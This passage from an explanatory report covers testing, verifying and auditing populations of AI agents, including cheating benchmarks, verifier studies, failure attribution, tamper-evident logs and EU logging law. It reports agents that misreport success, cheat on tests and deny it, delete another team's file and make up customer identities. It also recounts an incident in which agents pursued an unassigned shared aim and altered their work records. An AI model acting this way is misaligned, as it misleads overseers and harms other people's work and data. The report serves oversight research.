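- The agent meets the stated goal by damaging something that nobody measures. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. At that rate, about ten of 500 workers would hand in seriously misleading reports.

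The deleted-file example comes from a test by the security company Gray Swan, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test runs models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes the average share of runs in which each model cheated. The last column below applies these rates to 500 workers.

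| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cheats among 500 workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about 255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 314 |

Choosing a better model makes a large difference, but even at a rate of 0.8%, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 500 workers cheats, if each acts independently. The rates are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the likely range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates should also be lower on tasks that offer fewer opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

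The way a population selects results can make cheating worse. Suppose 500 workers attempt the same hard task, which honest workers solve 1% of the time, and 4% of the workers cheat and always pass. About 20 cheating results and five honest ones pass the check, so a planner that picks a passing result at random has an 80% chance of picking a cheating one. If honest workers solve the task 90% of the time, only about 4% of the passing results come from cheating. Unusual success on a very hard task is therefore a reason to inspect the result more closely.

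The security exercises show that a pass rate can include a lot of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 tasks. When they weren't warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and agents shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

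Asking agents afterwards whether they did what was intended is unreliable. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The check is safer where the worker cannot change it. The harness can take the worker's code, restore the original test files and run everything in a clean copy with no internet access. It can also count the tests before and after the work, which would have exposed the deleted one. A few hidden tests make it harder to write code that passes only the visible ones. However, hidden tests must not check for requirements the worker never received, or honest work will fail.

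### What happens after a block

A verifier can also check each action before it happens and block those that break a rule. The result most often cited against this approach comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in tau-Bench's simulated shop and airline. With 94% of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

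The study compared agents acting alone with agents that had a planner and a verifier. Some of the verifiers had a copy of the company's rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. Every role used the same small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the system let the agent's last proposal through. A task counted as a *safe success* if the final records were right and the agent had broken no rule.

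| Model and task | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was as rare or rarer without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. Across all settings, safe success ranged from 0% to 2.6% without a verifier and from 0% to 5.3% with one. The verifier did little to reduce the agents' success, but it rarely turned an unsafe success into a safe one.

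After the verifier rejected an action, agents sometimes corrected the problem and finished the task, but more often they failed to find an acceptable alternative. In one case, an airline agent tried to change a flight without confirming the customer's identity. The verifier rejected the change and named the missing step, and the agent apologised, asked for identification and finished the task safely. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 8 of 25 safety rejections in the airline setting and from none of three in the shop setting.

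The most common violation was making up information. One customer in the simulated shop was reluctant to share personal details, so an agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop accepted this. The agent had never confirmed the customer's identity, but the task counted as a success because the check covered only the final records, which were right.

The 94% figure for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop is hard to reconcile with the other results, because about 97% of its successful runs with a rule-checking verifier still broke a rule. If each bad action independently had a 94% chance of being stopped, an agent would have to attempt about 59 of them per run for that many runs to contain a violation. But a run allowed at most 45 attempts, three in each of 15 turns. The verifier and the program that labelled violations afterwards may have used different criteria.

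Adding the planner and verifier multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. If price is proportional to token use, the bill for 500 workers each doing one $2 task would rise from $1,000 to between $2,000 and $2,800.

These results are weak evidence about current populations. Both models are small, and each completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even when it could break the rules freely, so there were few successful runs for a verifier to make safe. Each model also checked its own work. Dantas and colleagues rate the finding at their lowest level of certainty and call for other researchers to repeat the study.

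Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the verifier with an ordinary program that rejects any customer or order number the agent did not get from an earlier lookup. In the owner's shop, such a program could block any charge to a subscriber whose record no tool had returned. They also recommend that a verifier show the agent what it may do next, as OpenAI's linters and Cramer's firewall do.

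## Auditing what the agents were trying to do

Some failures get past every check, and nobody notices them until weeks later. An auditor then has to trace the records back from the result to the request and decide whether the specification, an agent or the harness caused the failure.

*TRACE* (2026), a study of how agents' mistakes follow from what they read, tests an agent that handles payments to suppliers by planting an outdated line in its instruction file. Under that line, invoices below $50,000 go to accounts payable, but the company's policy sets the limit at $25,000. When a user asks the agent to pay a $45,000 invoice, the invoice goes to accounts payable instead of the procurement department. In two later steps, the agent ignores data showing that the invoice needs procurement's review and that approval is still pending.

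| Audit question | Answer | Record that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person ask for? | Payment of a $45,000 invoice | The original request |
| How did the agent interpret it? | As a routine invoice under $50,000 | The instruction file as the agent read it that day |
| Who authorised each step? | The user requested payment, but procurement had not approved it | The approval status at each step |
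| Where did the work depart from the request? | At the choice of department | The company policy then in force |
| What was the cause? | The outdated line, and later steps that ignored the missing approval | A second run with the line corrected |

The last question has more than one answer. The agent would have chosen procurement if the file had contained the right limit, so the specification was a cause. But the later steps could also have stopped the invoice, as could a harness that refused any payment without approval. If the audit lists only the outdated line, someone will correct it, but the harness rule would also protect the company from the next outdated line. An audit is therefore more useful if it lists every change that would have prevented the failure.

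In a population, one agent's output is often another agent's instruction, which makes it harder to tell a bad specification from a bad worker. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable rule that attributes an error to the instruction if the instruction already contains it and the recipient carries it out, and to the recipient only if the recipient departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own. If a planner leaves out the date when it tells a worker to "take care with live subscriptions", and the worker converts them on a Saturday, the error is the planner's under this rule.

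Sometimes a run fails even though no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Auditing by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure. The resulting dataset, Who&When, names the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the earliest such step counts. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is

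t* = min {t : Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0}

The best results from language models in 2025 were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Methods have improved since then, but how much depends on where the failures come from. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to score each step by its words and letter sequences and pick the highest-scoring step. They tested it on Who&When Pro, which consists of successful runs that researchers made fail by inserting one error (*ReCast*, 2026). They also tested it on natural failures, including the TraceElephant dataset from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). The table also includes the best result on LongRCA Bench, whose runs average 156 steps.

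| Test | Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 with an inserted error | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | RecordRoute | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 natural | RCTA, which compares steps with earlier instructions | 24.1% |

Inserted errors seem to be easy to find because inserting them leaves other cues in the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs from one system in Who&When Pro. A simple classifier that read each step separately found the inserted error in all 311. It must have relied on wording alone, because it could not compare a claim such as "the book is ready to place" with an earlier step in which the agent failed to find the book. In this system, the agents' written reasoning also stops after the inserted error. Models trained on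 the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

Xu and Gao did not test RecordRoute, but it also relies on wording. When Duan and colleagues hid the words that carry the content, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the faulty steps on Who&When Pro. It can apparently find most inserted errors without knowing what the agents were doing, so the 90.9% score is a poor guide to how it would do in a real audit. The scores on natural failures are more relevant.

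People find this difficult too. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and the same responsible role 66.1% of the time, so some of the models' wrong answers may be defensible. However, RCTA's score of 51.1% for the responsible role is only 10.8 points higher than the 40.3% it would get by always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task.

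### Rerunning instead of reading

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or just happened alongside it. They want auditors to restore the agent to a point in the middle of its run, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue. The shop could do this on a copy of its records, running the worker 20 times with the planner's wording and 20 times with the owner's. If the worker converts live subscriptions in 15 of the runs with the planner's wording and in none with the owner's, the wording was a cause.

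Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to measure where runs go wrong. Let V(t) be the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t. The damage done at that step is

D(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate and ends at zero, so the damage from all the steps adds up to that rate. Suppose an agent usually succeeds 60% of the time. It misreads a file, which lowers its chance of success to 50%. It then adopts a wrong diagnosis, which lowers the chance to 10%, and submits a bad repair, which lowers it to zero. The diagnosis accounts for two-thirds of the loss, and the other two steps account for a sixth each.

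Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs of a coding agent. Only seven of the 188 answers named the most damaging step. At two-thirds of the labelled steps the researchers tested, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. A human annotator did little better, choosing the right step in two of 30 runs. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. The models may have found real mistakes, but often not ones that mattered to the outcome.

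Measuring one failed run takes 331 continuations. If each continuation cost as much as a whole $2 task, auditing one failure would cost about $660. Replay also has to be exact, and Shen and colleagues managed that for only 70 of the 94 runs they tried. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the same saved states several times, and the copies always agreed with each other but didn't always match the original run. They differed from it in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed the differences.

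A bad brief would leave a different pattern from a bad step. If the brief misstates what the person wants, nearly every run fails by the person's standard, so V starts close to zero and no step lowers it much. Shen and colleagues left out tasks that the agent almost never solved, because those tasks had no large drop in V to locate. An auditor who finds such a task has reason to examine the brief and the harness before blaming an agent, although the task may simply be too hard for the model.

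Other failures are omissions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that most failures in simulated retail and airline tasks had no single action that made success impossible. Similarly, the shop's renewals failed because no planner had given anyone the task of moving the subscribers' cards, not because of anything a worker did.

### Tamper-evident logs and audit agents

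An audit is only as good as its records. A *tamper-evident log* cannot stop someone from changing a record, but it makes the change detectable. In the usual design, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that entry 41 used. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the owner should regularly store the latest hash somewhere the agents cannot reach.

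Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, combines signed records with separate *audit agents* that check the work as it happens. The person who deploys an agent first writes an Intent Specification, a file containing the goal, forbidden actions, policies and conditions that call for extra checks. Whenever the agent uses a tool, a separate service signs a receipt:

R = (ID, tool, hash of the input, hash of the output, time, signature)

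The receipt contains hashes instead of text, so an auditor also needs the original text. Gupta's receipts have no field linking each one to the previous one, so a deleted receipt could go unnoticed unless the log adds such a link.

The audit agents are small models and rule-based programs that compare the receipts with the Intent Specification. If their combined score falls below a threshold, the working agent must explain how its action serves the goal, and the service signs the explanation too. A controller can then pause the working agent or block its tools. Gupta keeps the audit agents simpler than the working agent, on the theory that this makes them harder to manipulate.

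Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, using agents with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Time to detect a violation | Time to stop it | False alarms | Episodes fully reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 s | 18.9 s | 15% | 62% |
| Simple log monitoring | 21.8 s | 11.3 s | 12% | 73% |
| Full system | 11.9 s | 9.2 s | 9% | 85% |

These figures are hard to rely on because the paper's text gives different ones. The text puts the time to stop a violation at about six seconds and the false-alarm rate under 7%, and it reports detection 12.4% faster than log monitoring, while the table implies 45%. The last column is supposed to count episodes that could be reconstructed from signed receipts, but the system without a verifier, which presumably had no receipts, scores 62%. If the 9% false-alarm rate applies to each run, 500 well-behaved workers would set off about 45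 false alarms.

Much of the paper is a proposal. It introduces a benchmark called OPERA, which would measure how detectable misaligned behaviour is, how quickly auditors catch an agent that hides it, and how well the checks withstand malicious prompts. Gupta reports no results under that name, and no results at all for agents that hide misaligned behaviour or for malicious prompts. The idea that one group of audit agents could watch many worker agents for collusion is also untested.

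None of this would have caught the outdated invoice limit. Every receipt would have been valid, and an audit agent that took its limit from the same file would have found nothing wrong.

### An investigation at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, audited what the whole population of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had been trying to do. The agents were meant to work separately, but they had adopted a shared aim that nobody had assigned and had altered some of the records of their work. As Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators agreed with OpenAI beforehand on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning,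 concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' communications. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Most of the entries were fragments of files, so they made up only about 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used software to reassemble the files and simple text patterns to sort the messages into types such as questions, results and coordination.

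A model picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, and the investigators matched writers with readers to find out who had assigned work to whom. One agent had sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

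Having nearly all the transcripts made a great difference. The first 285 or so, which OpenAI had selected, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Until the third visit, the investigators thought the name of an important coordinating agent referred to a phase of a project. They then tested how complete the larger set was by trying to trace 100 random messages to their writers. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the activity, though one miss in 100 is also consistent with a share of about 95%.

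Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents when this did not benefit the agent's own task. The work cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, in computing credits provided by OpenAI. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

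GPT-5.6 Sol was itself about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were. The investigators took a while to catch some of its errors, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using an auditing model that had no part in the incident would remove one reason for suspicion, but that model could still make the same kinds of mistakes.

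Altered records, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts, also limited the audit. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they could have missed subtler ones.

The investigation partly explains the agents' behaviour. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as specified, which pushed agents to look for other ways to pass. The agents also received requests from each other and may have treated them as instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. The investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

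OpenAI could also redact the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls.

### What the law requires companies to record

METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some records, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different rule.

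Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The shop's move would probably not be high-risk, but the credit rules might apply if the owner also had agents decide which customers could pay in instalments.

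The Act's logging requirements mainly cover what a system does. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act does not explicitly require them to include the user's request, an agent's interpretation of it, or the wording of tasks passed between agents. A company could probably comply by logging every important tool call but none of the instructions. The most detailed requirements are for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Those names help establish who approved a step, but the log need not include the reason for the search.

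In the Act, "intended purpose" means the use for which the provider designed the system. A system designed to rank job applicants has the same intended purpose whether an employer asks it for the best candidates or the cheapest.

If the shop kept its own logs for six months, they would cover the failed monthly renewals, but the shop would delete the logs before some yearly subscriptions came up for renewal.
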